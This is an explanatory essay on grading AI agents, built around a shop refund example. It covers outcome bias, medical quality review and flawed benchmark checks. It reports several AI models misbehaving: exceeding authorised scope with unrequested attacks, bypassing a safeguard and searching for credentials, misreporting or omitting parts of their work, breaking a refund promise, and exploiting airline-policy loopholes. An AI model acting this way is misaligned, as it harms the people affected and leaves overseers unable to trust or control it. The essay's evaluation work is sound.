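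An agent that asks for permission also needs to know what counts as a valid answer. In a simulation run by AISI, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra often asked before it acted outside its scope, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The thumbs-up in the shop is a milder version of the same problem, so the shop has to specify who can approve a refund, what form the approval must take, and what the agent should do if no valid answer arrives.

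### Whose interest decides

The customer and the shop often want different things. An agent might persuade a customer who is entitled to $140 to take store credit, which keeps the money in the business. It might also refund a sympathetic customer on day 31, against the shop's policy. A grader that measured revenue would reward the first decision, and one that measured customer satisfaction would reward the second. If the coat came from an outside seller who pays for refunds, a payment might please both the shop and the customer at the seller's expense.

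A simulated vending business shows what can happen when instructions mention only one interest. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a test in which each model had to maximise its bank balance after one simulated year. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, ahead of Gemini 3 with $5,478 and ChatGPT 5.2 with $3,591. It also agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar and then didn't. Opus 4.6 made the best decisions of the three models by the only criterion in its instructions, and anyone who objects to the broken promise is applying a rule about customers that those instructions didn't contain. In a later test of this kind, Claude Opus 5 paid customers just $8.54 in refunds across six simulations, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

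An order of priority resolves many of these conflicts. The shop could put legal duties and promises to customers and sellers first, its own policy second, and the customer's wishes third, where the policy leaves a choice. The day-31 refund then fails the standard, as does talking a customer out of money the shop owes them.

### A loophole in an airline's booking policy

The best-known contested case of this kind comes from the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The airline's policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket. When a customer asks for such a change, the benchmark scores refusal as correct.

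A grader recorded a failure for Claude Opus 4.5 on a task where the model found a way to move a distressed customer's flights two days later. The customer had a basic economy ticket, and basic economy flights can't be modified. However, one clause lets any passenger change cabin while keeping the same flights, and passengers in higher cabins can change their flights. The model planned to upgrade the customer first and then move the flights. Its reasoning, quoted in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, included the fact that this would cost the customer more.

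In the model's system card, a document about its capabilities and safety, Anthropic describes a second loophole, in which the model cancelled a basic economy booking and made a new one for the desired dates, reasoning that this was not a "modification". In a variant of the upgrade route, the model could move the customer back to a lower cabin after changing the flights. Nobody had instructed the model to look for loopholes, and it did this across several versions during development. Anthropic thinks empathy for the customers drove the behaviour. In one case, where a customer had to rebook after a death in the family, the model's reasoning included the words "This is heartbreaking".

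The first reason to grade the decision a fail is that it defeats the purpose of the rule. A ban on changes achieves little if an agent can get around it in two steps, and the system card describes the result as something "the policy was designed to prevent". The agent works for the airline, which presumably sells basic economy cheaply because those passengers give up the right to change flights. The variant that ends with a downgrade is especially hard to defend, because the customer could then hold a basic economy ticket on different flights, which the airline had ruled out.

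The case for a pass begins with the policy's wording, which permits each step of the upgrade route and explicitly allows cabin changes for basic economy. The customer pays the difference and receives a ticket that allows new flights. If the customer had asked for an upgrade on Monday and new flights on Tuesday, the agent would have had no obvious reason to refuse either request. In its launch post, Anthropic calls the solution "legitimate" and says it failed because the benchmark did not account for it. Anthropic also concedes that clever ways around intended constraints could, in other settings, count as reward hacking, in which a model games its rules or objectives.

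Anthropic's own documents therefore contain arguments for both verdicts. The missing clause concerns authority. The airline had not specified whether it was banning a method (changing the booking directly) or an outcome (a basic economy customer ending up on different flights by any means). If it meant to ban the outcome, every version of the loophole would fail. If it meant to ban only the method, it could write that passengers who pay for a higher cabin may then change their flights. The upgrade would then pass, but cancelling and rebooking would need a separate sentence. A rule about whose interest comes first would not be enough, because even a rule that favours the customer wherever the policy leaves a choice requires knowing whether the policy leaves one here.

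Anthropic tried the first remedy, and the model stopped using the loopholes once the policy made clear that it was meant to prevent any path to a modification. This suggests that the model had been relying on a gap in the wording and would follow the rule when it was explicit. The result doesn't show which verdict was right under the original wording.

Anthropic also corrected the airline tasks and submitted its corrections to the benchmark's authors.

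| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were level on the original tasks but about ten points apart on the corrected ones. Opus 4.1 went from seven points behind Sonnet 4.5 to half a point ahead. The loopholes account for only part of these changes, because Anthropic fixed other errors in the tasks and grading at the same time. Anthropic advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow a policy.

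### Combining a result with limits on conduct

After defining the required result and the limits on how the agent may reach it, the shop needs a rule for combining them. Anthropic lists three options for tasks with several graders: every grader must pass, a weighted total must reach a threshold, or a hybrid of the two. The shop could also report separately whether the agent achieved the result and whether it stayed within the limits.

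Suppose the agent reaches the required result in 90% of runs and stays within its limits in 95%. These figures alone don't give the share of runs that do both. If a is the first share and b the second, the share that do both lies between

a + b − 1 and the smaller of a and b,

or between 85% and 90% here. Where it falls depends on which runs contain the breaches.

| Where the breaches occur | Both | Result only | Limits only | Neither |
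|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in runs that miss the result | 90% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Independently of the result | 85.5% | 4.5% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| Only in runs that reach the result | 85% | 5% | 10% | 0% |

An agent that breaks rules because it is confused will probably also fail to get the result in those runs, so the share of runs that satisfy everything will be near 90%. If the agent breaks rules as a shortcut, the share will be closer to 85%. In the ten coat runs, both breaches occurred in runs where the customer got the money, so the share was 80%, the lowest possible value.

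Requiring a decision to pass every item on a list suits limits that the agent must never cross, but it becomes harsh as the list grows. If an agent meets each of seven requirements in 95% of runs, it could meet all seven in as few as 65% of runs, or about 70% if the failures were independent. Under this rule, a clumsy sentence to the customer would also count as much as an unapproved payment.

A weighted score avoids this problem but can let a serious breach pass. Suppose the shop gives 40 points for the correct refund and 20 each for approval, an identity check and a clear explanation, with a pass mark of 75. A run without approval scores 80 and passes. Missing a single item fails a run only if that item is worth more than 25 points, the difference between 100 and the pass mark, so the agent could skip approval every time and still pass. Raising the mark to 85 would make every item compulsory,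 so the weights would no longer affect the verdict.

Averages over many runs have the same weakness. An agent that scores 100 points in eight coat runs and 80 in two runs where it skips approval averages 96. An agent that always gets approval but explains itself badly in two runs also averages 96. Lassiter and Bent describe the Tool Dexterity Index of AlShikh and colleagues, which has this weakness too. It gives 1 point for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, and divides the total by the number of opportunities. Over 60 opportunities, an agent that misuses a tool three times scores 0.90, and in the shop those misuses could all be unapproved refunds. An agent that ignores a better tool four times also scores 0.90.

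Rare breaches barely change an average. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the security company Socket, cites a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for more serious misconduct, including bypassing a production safeguard. Even if each flag came from a different task, more than 99.9% of the tasks had none. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 such flags. Astra also received fewer misalignment flags overall than Sol but more for searching for credentials, so a single total would have hidden the one category that got worse.

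Separate reporting avoids these problems, which is why Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety metrics out of the overall reliability score. The report must still include the share of runs that satisfy both requirements, because readers can't calculate it from the two separate rates. A buyer choosing between an agent that finishes more tasks and one that breaks fewer rules must also decide how much each advantage matters. For the shop, a hybrid rule is probably best. A run would pass only if the agent produced the right result and stayed within its authority, and the quality of the explanation would get a separate score.

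### Authorised scope in 2026

During 2026, evaluators and developers began to consider authorised scope when judging whether a model was fit for use. In August, AISI warned that agents can cause harm by exceeding their authorised scope, even when nobody misuses them. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during AISI's tests. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) summarises AISI's statement.

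In an evaluation AISI published in September, GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of simulated runs. Two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, did so in 6.3% and none of the runs, respectively. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity, and it cautions that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation.

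AISI then rewrote the instructions so that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally completed attacks outside that scope. Clearer wording had removed the unwanted behaviour in the airline tasks, but it did not remove all of it here. An explicit clause makes it clear how to judge such a run, but the agent may still break the rule.

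OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*, a Russian-language report, describes an internal test modelled on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. Astra never exceeded its permissions in this test, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both sets of results can be right because they come from different situations. A figure for how often an agent stays within its limits therefore needs a description of the test conditions, just as a success rate does. OpenAI cautions in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

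Later that month, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation or on how it described its work to users.

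Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had also improved, in that it was less likely to stop before finishing a task. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. A measure of completed tasks alone would probably have favoured the new version. OpenAI in effect treated conduct as a separate requirement that better results could not offset.

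In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work. Its system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that it performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when describing its work. In the shop, such an agent might report that it had resolved the coat refund but not mention that the manager never replied. Whether that run passes depends on whether the shop's standard covers the agent's account of its work.

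## Judging the decision or judging its result

If the warehouse adds its note about make-up on the coat's collar only after the agent has issued the refund, the shop loses $140 on a refund that any careful employee would have approved. Whether the run passes depends on whether the shop judges the agent's decision or its result.

Decision analysts judge a decision separately from its result. Ronald Howard, the engineer who named decision analysis in the 1960s, held that a good decision follows logically from the options, information and preferences someone has at the time. A good outcome is one the person wanted, and either can occur without the other. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, trace the complaint that people confuse the two to a logic textbook of 1662. They also quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who called a decision "a bet" that one should judge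 by the stakes and the odds.

### A $20 payment

Suppose the agent must send a $100 replacement coat to an area where three parcels in ten go missing. For an extra $20, it can use a courier who never loses one. Without the courier, the shop loses an average of 0.3 × $100, or $30 a parcel. Paying therefore saves $10 on average, and a shop that can easily absorb a $100 loss should want the agent to pay.

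In 70% of cases, however, the ordinary parcel would have arrived. In a simulated test the grader can see this, and a grader who looks only at the result will call the $20 wasted. An agent that always pays then gets a pass rate of 30%, while one that never pays gets 70%, even though never paying costs the shop 50% more on average. More runs won't correct this ranking, because they only bring the measured rates closer to 30% and 70%.

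A grader who adds up the costs does better than one who counts the payments that turned out to be necessary, because luck cancels out of an average cost but not out of that count. The agent that never pays comes out cheaper 70% of the time on a single parcel, about 15% of the time over ten parcels, and about 1% of the time over 100.

Judging the choice itself requires the odds the agent could have known. Paying is right whenever the chance of loss exceeds 20%, so the same payment would be a mistake in an area where one parcel in ten disappears. As with the warehouse note, the judgment should also take into account information the agent could have obtained. If a free lookup showed which parcels would go missing, the agent could pay only for those, at an average cost of $6 a parcel. Skipping the lookup would then be a bad decision, even in a run where the courier saved the coat.

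### What knowing the result does to reviewers

Baron and Hershey argue that a reviewer can learn about a decision from its result only when the result is a clue to what the decision maker knew. They tested whether people give results more weight than this justifies by telling subjects everything the decision maker knew and varying the result.

In the first of five experiments, 20 students rated medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70 but would kill 8% of patients. The students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, success added 0.70 to the rating. The students saw both versions of each case and many repeated their earlier answer from memory, which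 probably made the effect smaller.

Subjects could suspect that the doctor in the medical cases knew something more, so another experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, subjects rated the gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the $200, they rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. People would probably also give less credit for choosing the safe $20 courier if the danger turned out not to have been there.

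In the last experiment, the less sensible decision had the better result. Students read about a classmate who drew two cards for both of them, with a red card winning them $20 each. The classmate drew first from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary deck, half red and half black. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has few red cards, than after a red one. Even so, of the 29 students who read that both draws won, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read that both draws lost, three became more willing and 12 less.

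Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Even the 44 participants who said that results should not count gave average ratings of 1.71 and 0.96. Most of the online participants thought they should consider the result, whereas seven of the eight students asked in the original experiment had said they should ignore it. Calling the effect a bias assumes the decision analysts' definition of a good decision. A reviewer who believes that results should count is applying a different criterion, and an instruction to "judge whether the agent decided well" doesn't rule that criterion out.

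Experts are susceptible too. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 real cases, covering eight recognised classes of complication, in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only the severity of the injury from temporary to permanent or the reverse. They randomly divided the original and altered cases into two sets and sent them to 112 practising anaesthesiologists, who didn't know the purpose of the study. Each reviewer used personal judgement to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

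In 15 of the 21 pairs, the reviewers rated the care significantly less favourably when the injury was permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points. Some of this may have been reasonable inference, since case summaries omit details and a severe injury could be a sign of an unrecorded mistake. But nothing else in the summaries justified rating the two cases in a pair differently, and a shift of about 30 points is larger than most differences between competing agents.

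Testers of agents can cut the transcript just before the result, ask for a verdict on the decision, and only then show the rest, a remedy hospital reviewers rarely have. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which drawing attention to the decision makers' intentions before the evaluation reduced the effect. All of these experiments tested people, so whether language model graders behave the same way must be tested separately.

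### Five reviews of the same patients

A reviewer who ignores the result still has to decide what to look for in the decision. *Quality-of-Care Assessment* (Brook and Appel, 1973) compared five methods of reviewing medical care by applying them to the care of the same 296 patients. Three use implicit criteria, which leave the standard to each reviewer's judgement, and two use explicit criteria, written before the review. *Quality of Health Care* (Brook, McGlynn and Cleary, 1996) describes the question each method is meant to answer.

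| What the reviewer judges | Criteria | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Implicit | Was the care adequate? |
| Outcome | Implicit | Could better care have improved the outcome? |
| Process and outcome | Implicit | Was the overall quality acceptable? |
| Process | Explicit | How many of the listed criteria did the care meet? |
| Outcome | Explicit | Do the results match those predicted for good care? |

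For patients with diabetes, an explicit list might include whether an ophthalmologist examined the patient's eyes that year and whether a professional examined the feet. A trained nurse or records technician can check these items without judging the case as a whole. In an explicit outcome review, reviewers might predict that 95% of a group will have normal blood sugar readings after a year of excellent care and 75% after average care, and then compare the actual figure with those predictions.

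When the same care of the same patients was judged by different methods, the share of patients whose care counted as adequate ranged from 1.4% (about four patients) under explicit process criteria to 63.2% (about 187) under implicit judgements of outcome.

The explicit process method is the strictest because it counts omissions that did no harm. Brook and colleagues give the example of heart attacks, where most patients who reach hospital survive even if the staff do nothing, and full treatment saves a few more. A reviewer using explicit process criteria would fail the care of every untreated patient and pass the care of every fully treated one. A reviewer who asks whether better care would have improved each outcome would find a much smaller difference between the two groups, because most of the untreated patients recovered anyway.

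Because the method requires every item to be met, longer lists make it harsher still. With 20 independent criteria, each met for 81% of patients, only about 1.5% of patients would count as having received adequate care, and real lists can be longer. McAuliffe (1979), in *Measuring the Quality of Medical Care*, cites the designers of a hospital audit who counted "many dozens of items" for all but the simplest diagnoses. He also notes that medical records are often incomplete, so a checker can fail a doctor for a step the doctor took but didn't write down.

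Brook and colleagues nevertheless defend the low figure, which they round to 2%. A patient who should have received a clot-dissolving drug but survived without it was lucky, and the researchers think few doctors would call that good care. But their defence requires the criteria to be correct, with rigorous clinical data and expert judgement behind them. Writing a criterion down doesn't make it correct. It helps two checkers reach the same verdict, but if the list includes a useless test, both will fail good care that omits it. Similarly, if a shop required its agent to quote the returns policy word for word in every refund, the rule would be explicit, but checkers applying it would fail many good refunds.

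The two methods at the extremes, 62 points apart, differ both in what they examine and in who sets the criteria, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap is due to explicitness.

Explicit lists can still be good for comparisons. Brook and colleagues describe a later national study of 11,250 patients at 297 hospitals. After adjustment for how ill patients were on arrival, the quarter of hospitals with the worst scores on explicit process criteria had about five or six more deaths per 100 admissions than the best quarter. This is good evidence that the lists measured something important, but it doesn't establish how many criteria a doctor must meet before care counts as adequate. A figure such as 1.4% depends heavily on that threshold.

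### The case for judging results

The designers of the hospital audit that McAuliffe cites chose to judge results rather than steps because they feared that lists of steps would penalise doctors who reached satisfactory results in other ways. They also feared that doctors would order tests to satisfy the list rather than because the patient needed them.

Agent developers have the same worry. Anthropic warns that graders written as code can reject valid variations that don't match the expected pattern. Its example grader for a refund requires the agent to call a particular tool that sends a confirmation. An agent that instead confirmed the refund in the chat would fail, even though the customer would be just as well informed. For coding agents, Anthropic says that evaluations typically rely on tests of the finished program and a language model's assessment of the code's quality, with other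 checks added only as needed.

McAuliffe replies that the damage depends on how rigidly reviewers apply the list. He adds that the rival audit, which judged results, also had to examine what the doctors had done whenever a result was bad, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the care was at fault.

Much of this dispute depends on why a step is on the list. The shop wants the manager's approval for its own sake, since it has decided who may spend its money, and a good result can't replace that approval. Looking up the order before messaging the manager is only a means to a correct refund, so an agent that messages the manager first and still gets everything right has done nothing wrong. A grader should therefore require steps that the shop wants for their own sake, and require a step that is only a means to a good result only if evidence shows that skipping it leads to worse results.

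Judging results also has the advantage that an agent's explanation can't change them. A transcript shows which records the agent opened and what it did next, but the agent's explanation for its choice is more output from the same model and may not describe what produced the decision. OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, sometimes misreported its own actions in tests. Baron and Hershey themselves accept that outcomes deserve more weight when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators.

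How much a single result indicates about a decision depends on how often careless and careful decisions lead to losses. Suppose half of an agent's decisions are careless, and 20% of the careless decisions and 5% of the careful ones lead to losses. After a loss, the probability that the decision was careless rises from 50% to 80%, which is a good reason to read the transcript. After a run without a loss, the probability falls only from 50% to 46%, so a good result is weak evidence of care.

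Reviewers also agree more easily on results than on process. In *Peer review of the quality of care*, reviewers reached fair to good agreement on five outcome measures but on no process measures. However, reviewers can agree on a result without knowing what caused it.

Averaging over many cases evens out luck, as the parcels showed, but it doesn't remove differences in the difficulty of the work. McAuliffe cites a study from the 1960s that found higher crude death rates in teaching and accredited hospitals than in others, most likely because the teaching and accredited hospitals treated sicker patients. In another study, of 34 hospitals, the type of operation and the patients' physical condition explained 74% of the variation in surgical death rates. Statistical adjustment can help, but it needs good data on each patient.

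Agents on a benchmark all attempt the same tasks, so differences in task difficulty don't distort a comparison of their results. Deployed agents often handle different tasks. For example, if a shop sends its angriest customers to its best agent, that agent may have the worst record.

### When each approach is sound

Brook and colleagues generally prefer to judge medical care by its process, but they favor using results for coronary bypass surgery. Researchers know how to adjust for differences between patients, and there is strong evidence that better care improves survival. Deaths are common enough to compare and occur soon after the operation. Much of what matters, such as the surgeon's skill, is also hard to capture in a list of steps.

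The shop's parcels meet similar conditions. The agent makes the same choice hundreds of times, and the losses are modest, frequent and visible within days. The shop can compare average costs without a theory of how the agent should reason about couriers.

Results are less informative when the harm is rare. McAuliffe points out that medical audits usually examined about 50 cases, while many checks exist to catch uncommon problems such as an allergic reaction to a drug. If the reaction affects one patient in 200, about 78% of 50-case samples will contain no such patient. In those samples, a doctor who never checks for the allergy will have the same results as one who always does, so reviewers can find the omission only by looking at whether the doctor checked.

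The number of test runs needed grows quickly as harm becomes rarer. A tester who wants 95% confidence that an agent causes a certain kind of harm in fewer than one run in 1,000 needs about 3,000 runs without a case of it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two agents with harm rates of 1% and 2%, the tester needs roughly 2,300 runs of each.

Rare, large losses make small samples misleading. Suppose a careless habit carries a one in 1,000 chance of losing $50,000, which costs an average of $50 per decision. A test of 100 decisions has about a 90% chance of showing no loss, and the tester will then conclude that the habit is free. Otherwise, the test will show an average loss of at least $500 per decision. For harm of this size, the shop should judge whether the agent took the risk, and do so in a simulation before the agent handles real money.

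A grader can judge the decision only by reconstructing what the agent knew. This is easiest in a simulation, where the tester sets the odds and the transcript contains everything the agent read. In live work, nobody has recorded the odds, such as three parcels in ten going missing, so the grader has to estimate them from similar deliveries. The grader should make this estimate before learning the result. Baron and Hershey describe earlier experiments by Baruch Fischhoff in which people who knew how a story had ended overestimated how likely that ending had seemed to others. If the record doesn't show what the agent saw, the grader can return "cannot tell" for the decision, and the shop has to rely on results over many runs.

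The two approaches can also check each other. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Methods of Quality Assessment and Assurance* (1990), one can test an outcome measure by checking whether patients with poor outcomes received deficient care and whether the deficiency caused the outcome. The shop could do the same by reading the transcripts behind its losses. It should also read a random sample of successful runs, because the losses don't include the two coat refunds that the agent paid without asking but in the right amount.

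## When instructions and automatic checks miss the intended standard

Even after a shop has fully defined its standard, it has to express it twice, once as instructions for the agent and once as a program that checks the agent's work. Either version can leave something out. For example, the shop might intend the manager to approve any refund above $100, but give the agent a returns policy that mentions only the 30-day limit, and check only that the ledger shows a payment of $140. An agent that refunds the $140 coat without asking the manager then follows its instructions and passes the check, but breaks the shop's rule.

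The pass rate measures only how often the agent passes the check. An agent can do everything it was told and still fail because the check is stricter than the instructions. It can also pass with work the shop would reject if the check is looser than what the shop intended. Both errors occur in the public benchmarks that developers use to compare agents, and several research teams have measured how much these errors change the scores.

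### How tests and end-state checks work

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, grades agents with software tests. Each problem is a fault that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and a developer later fixed. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a proposed change to the code). Brand and Denain explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025) that the grader then runs two groups of tests. Tests that failed on the old code check whether the patch fixes the fault, and tests that passed on the old code check whether the patch breaks something else. The patch has to pass all the tests, which the agent never sees.

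The projects' developers wrote most of these tests to check their own fixes, before anyone planned to grade other solutions with them. The benchmark works as intended only if every correct patch passes them and every incorrect one fails.

An end-state check examines the environment after the run. According to Anthropic, the scripts in OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, inspect files, application settings, databases and screen elements. WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, checks that an order exists in the site's records, because a confirmation page could appear even if no order was recorded.

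*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for a check of this kind. It should accept every end state that a successful run could produce. It should also cover parts of the environment that the task gives the agent no reason to touch. The correct state should be complex enough that an agent is unlikely to reach it through trivial or random changes. The shop's ledger check fails the second condition because it would miss a change to the customer's address.

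### Requirements the agent never saw

The Terminal-Bench tasks that didn't say where to save a script are a simple example of instructions that omit something the check requires. An agent could write a perfect script and still fail by saving it in the wrong place, or pass because it happened to guess the path. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution that passes every grader, and suspecting the task before the agent if none of 100 runs succeeds.

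A reference solution proves that the task is solvable, but it may not reveal that the instructions omit a file path, because the person who writes it often knows what the tests require. Giving only the instructions to someone who hasn't seen the grader is a better way to find such omissions.

Instructions and checks can also contradict each other. Anthropic reports that in some tasks in METR's time horizon benchmark, the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader required agents to exceed it. Models that stopped at the stated score failed, while models that ignored the instruction did better. On another benchmark, CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42%. A researcher at Anthropic then found ambiguous instructions, tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected the answer 96.12 because it expected 96.124991. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic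 fixed these faults and moved the model to less restrictive agent software. Because Anthropic made both changes, the 53-point rise can't be attributed entirely to the grading and instructions.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran a more controlled test on OSWorld. They suspected that agents sometimes failed because an instruction had several reasonable readings and the evaluation script accepted only one. In one task, the user wants Times New Roman as "the default font". The GPT-5 agent changed the default for the open document, but the script checked the default for all future documents. In another, Kimi K2.5 was asked to add a "note" to a slide and added a comment, but the script checked for speaker notes. An agent whose reading varies between runs will pass some and fail others, even if it carries out each reading correctly.

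The researchers gave GPT-5 each task's original instruction, a screenshot of the starting state, the task's configuration and the code of the evaluation script. They asked it to find what the script checked that the instruction left unclear, and to rewrite the instruction by adding only those details in the tone of an ordinary request. Three agents then each attempted the tasks three times with the original instructions and three times with the rewritten ones.

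| Agent | Instructions | Pass rate | pass^3 | Net gain in tasks solved every time | Change in successes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original | 0.576 | 0.454 | | |
| GPT-5 | Rewritten | 0.681 | 0.576 | 48* | 0.327* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Original | 0.702 | 0.612 | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Rewritten | 0.731 | 0.673 | 22* | 0.089 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Original | 0.508 | 0.357 | | |
| Kimi K2.5 | Rewritten | 0.555 | 0.382 | 9 | 0.141* |

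An asterisk marks a change statistically significant at the 5% level. The net gain is the number of tasks that the agent began to solve in all three runs, minus the number that it stopped solving in all three. McNemar's test assesses the net gain using the statistic (b − c)²/(b + c), where b is the number of tasks that improved and c is the number that got worse. The statistic is large when the changes go mostly in one direction. For the last column, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares the number of successes on each task, so it also counts an improvement from one success to two.

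GPT-5 improved significantly on both tests. The number of tasks Claude solved in all three attempts rose significantly, but its average number of successes per task did not. For Kimi, only the average rose significantly, so the evidence that rewriting raised its pass^3 is weak.

Even with the rewritten instructions, all three agents failed some tasks that they completed on other attempts. The difference between the pass rate and pass^3, a rough measure of this inconsistency, fell from 12.2 to 10.5 points for GPT-5 and from 9.0 to 5.8 for Claude, but rose from 15.1 to 17.3 for Kimi. For GPT-5 and Kimi, clearer instructions mostly raised the number of successes and did little to make the agents more consistent.

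In a second experiment, the agents worked from the original instructions but could retry up to five times after a failure. When they were told only that the attempt had failed, pass^3 was 0.557 for GPT-5, 0.668 for Claude and 0.496 for Kimi. When a language model playing the user explained what was wrong, the figures rose to 0.632, 0.706 and 0.634. For GPT-5 and Claude, one attempt with rewritten instructions was slightly more reliable than repeated attempts without an explanation, but Kimi did much better with the retries.

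### Clearer instructions or easier tasks

GPT-5 read the evaluation scripts before it rewrote the instructions, so it could add answers to them as well as requirements. One task asks the agent to find the discussion with the most replies on a website. The rewritten instruction named the discussion and gave its web address, so the agent no longer had to search for it.

To guard against this, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared runs of GPT-5 and Claude under both versions of each instruction, used a language model to look for the cause of any difference, and reviewed the tasks with large shifts by hand. They corrected 25 of the 361 tasks because the new wording had made five trivial and 20 impossible. One impossible version asked the agent to darken a picture that the user wanted brighter, because a function in the script had a misleading name.

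A review of tasks with large shifts in success rate will probably miss a hint that raises an agent from one success in three runs to two. Some hints also remained in the tasks with large shifts. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to add the researcher Yann LeCun to a spreadsheet using his Google Scholar profile. The new instruction specified the columns, the type of citation count and which paper to list, which the agent needed to know. It also gave the profile's address, which spared the agent a search that had stopped some earlier runs. The success rate rose from 0% to 100%, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the requirements from that of the address.

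Another rewritten instruction reproduced a mistake in the check. The user wanted the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but the faulty script accepted only a document with exactly three pieces of text. GPT-5 changed "5" to "three" in the instruction, and all three runs then passed. In the paper's analysis, this counts as a clear improvement in alignment. The instruction now matched the script, but a user who needed five addresses would get three, so the script should have been corrected instead.

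The simulated user's explanations have the same weakness. Claude had to turn off the "Dim screen when inactive" setting, and did. But the script checked a different setting, the delay before the computer counts as inactive. The simulated user then told Claude that setting's exact name and required value. Claude passed on its second attempt, although its first was closer to the request.

The 12-point rise in GPT-5's pass^3 therefore reflects clearer criteria, hints, and requests that the rewriter changed to fit faulty scripts, so it probably overstates the effect of clarity alone. The experiment had no third set of instructions with hints but no added criteria, which would have helped to separate these effects. The rise is still good evidence that task wording accounts for a noticeable part of what looks like unreliable behaviour, because several failed first attempts were reasonable answers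 to the instructions as written.

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by telling the agent what a correct result must satisfy without telling it how to find one. The shop should tell its agent that refunds above $100 need approval, but not that the coat costs $140, because looking up the price is part of the job. The shop should also base the instructions on its standard rather than on the ledger check. If GPT-5 rewrote them from the ledger check, it might add the exact refund amount, but nothing in the check would lead it to mention the manager's approval.

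### Passing without doing the work

Zhu and colleagues turned their conditions for a good benchmark into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They drew it from their own experience, published guidance and known problems with agent benchmarks, and organised it around two kinds of validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. A test of research skills lacks this if the answers are in a folder the agent can open, even if the grader never makes a mistake. Outcome validity means that the grader records a success if and only if the agent has completed the task. A coding benchmark lacks this if its tests skip the feature that the user requested.

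In their best-known example, an agent that does nothing passes some of the tasks in τ-bench. Some requests in the benchmark are impossible under the policy, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, but so does an empty reply, so the check passes both. An agent that returns only empty replies passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, so it must have failed some of the tasks that an empty reply passes.

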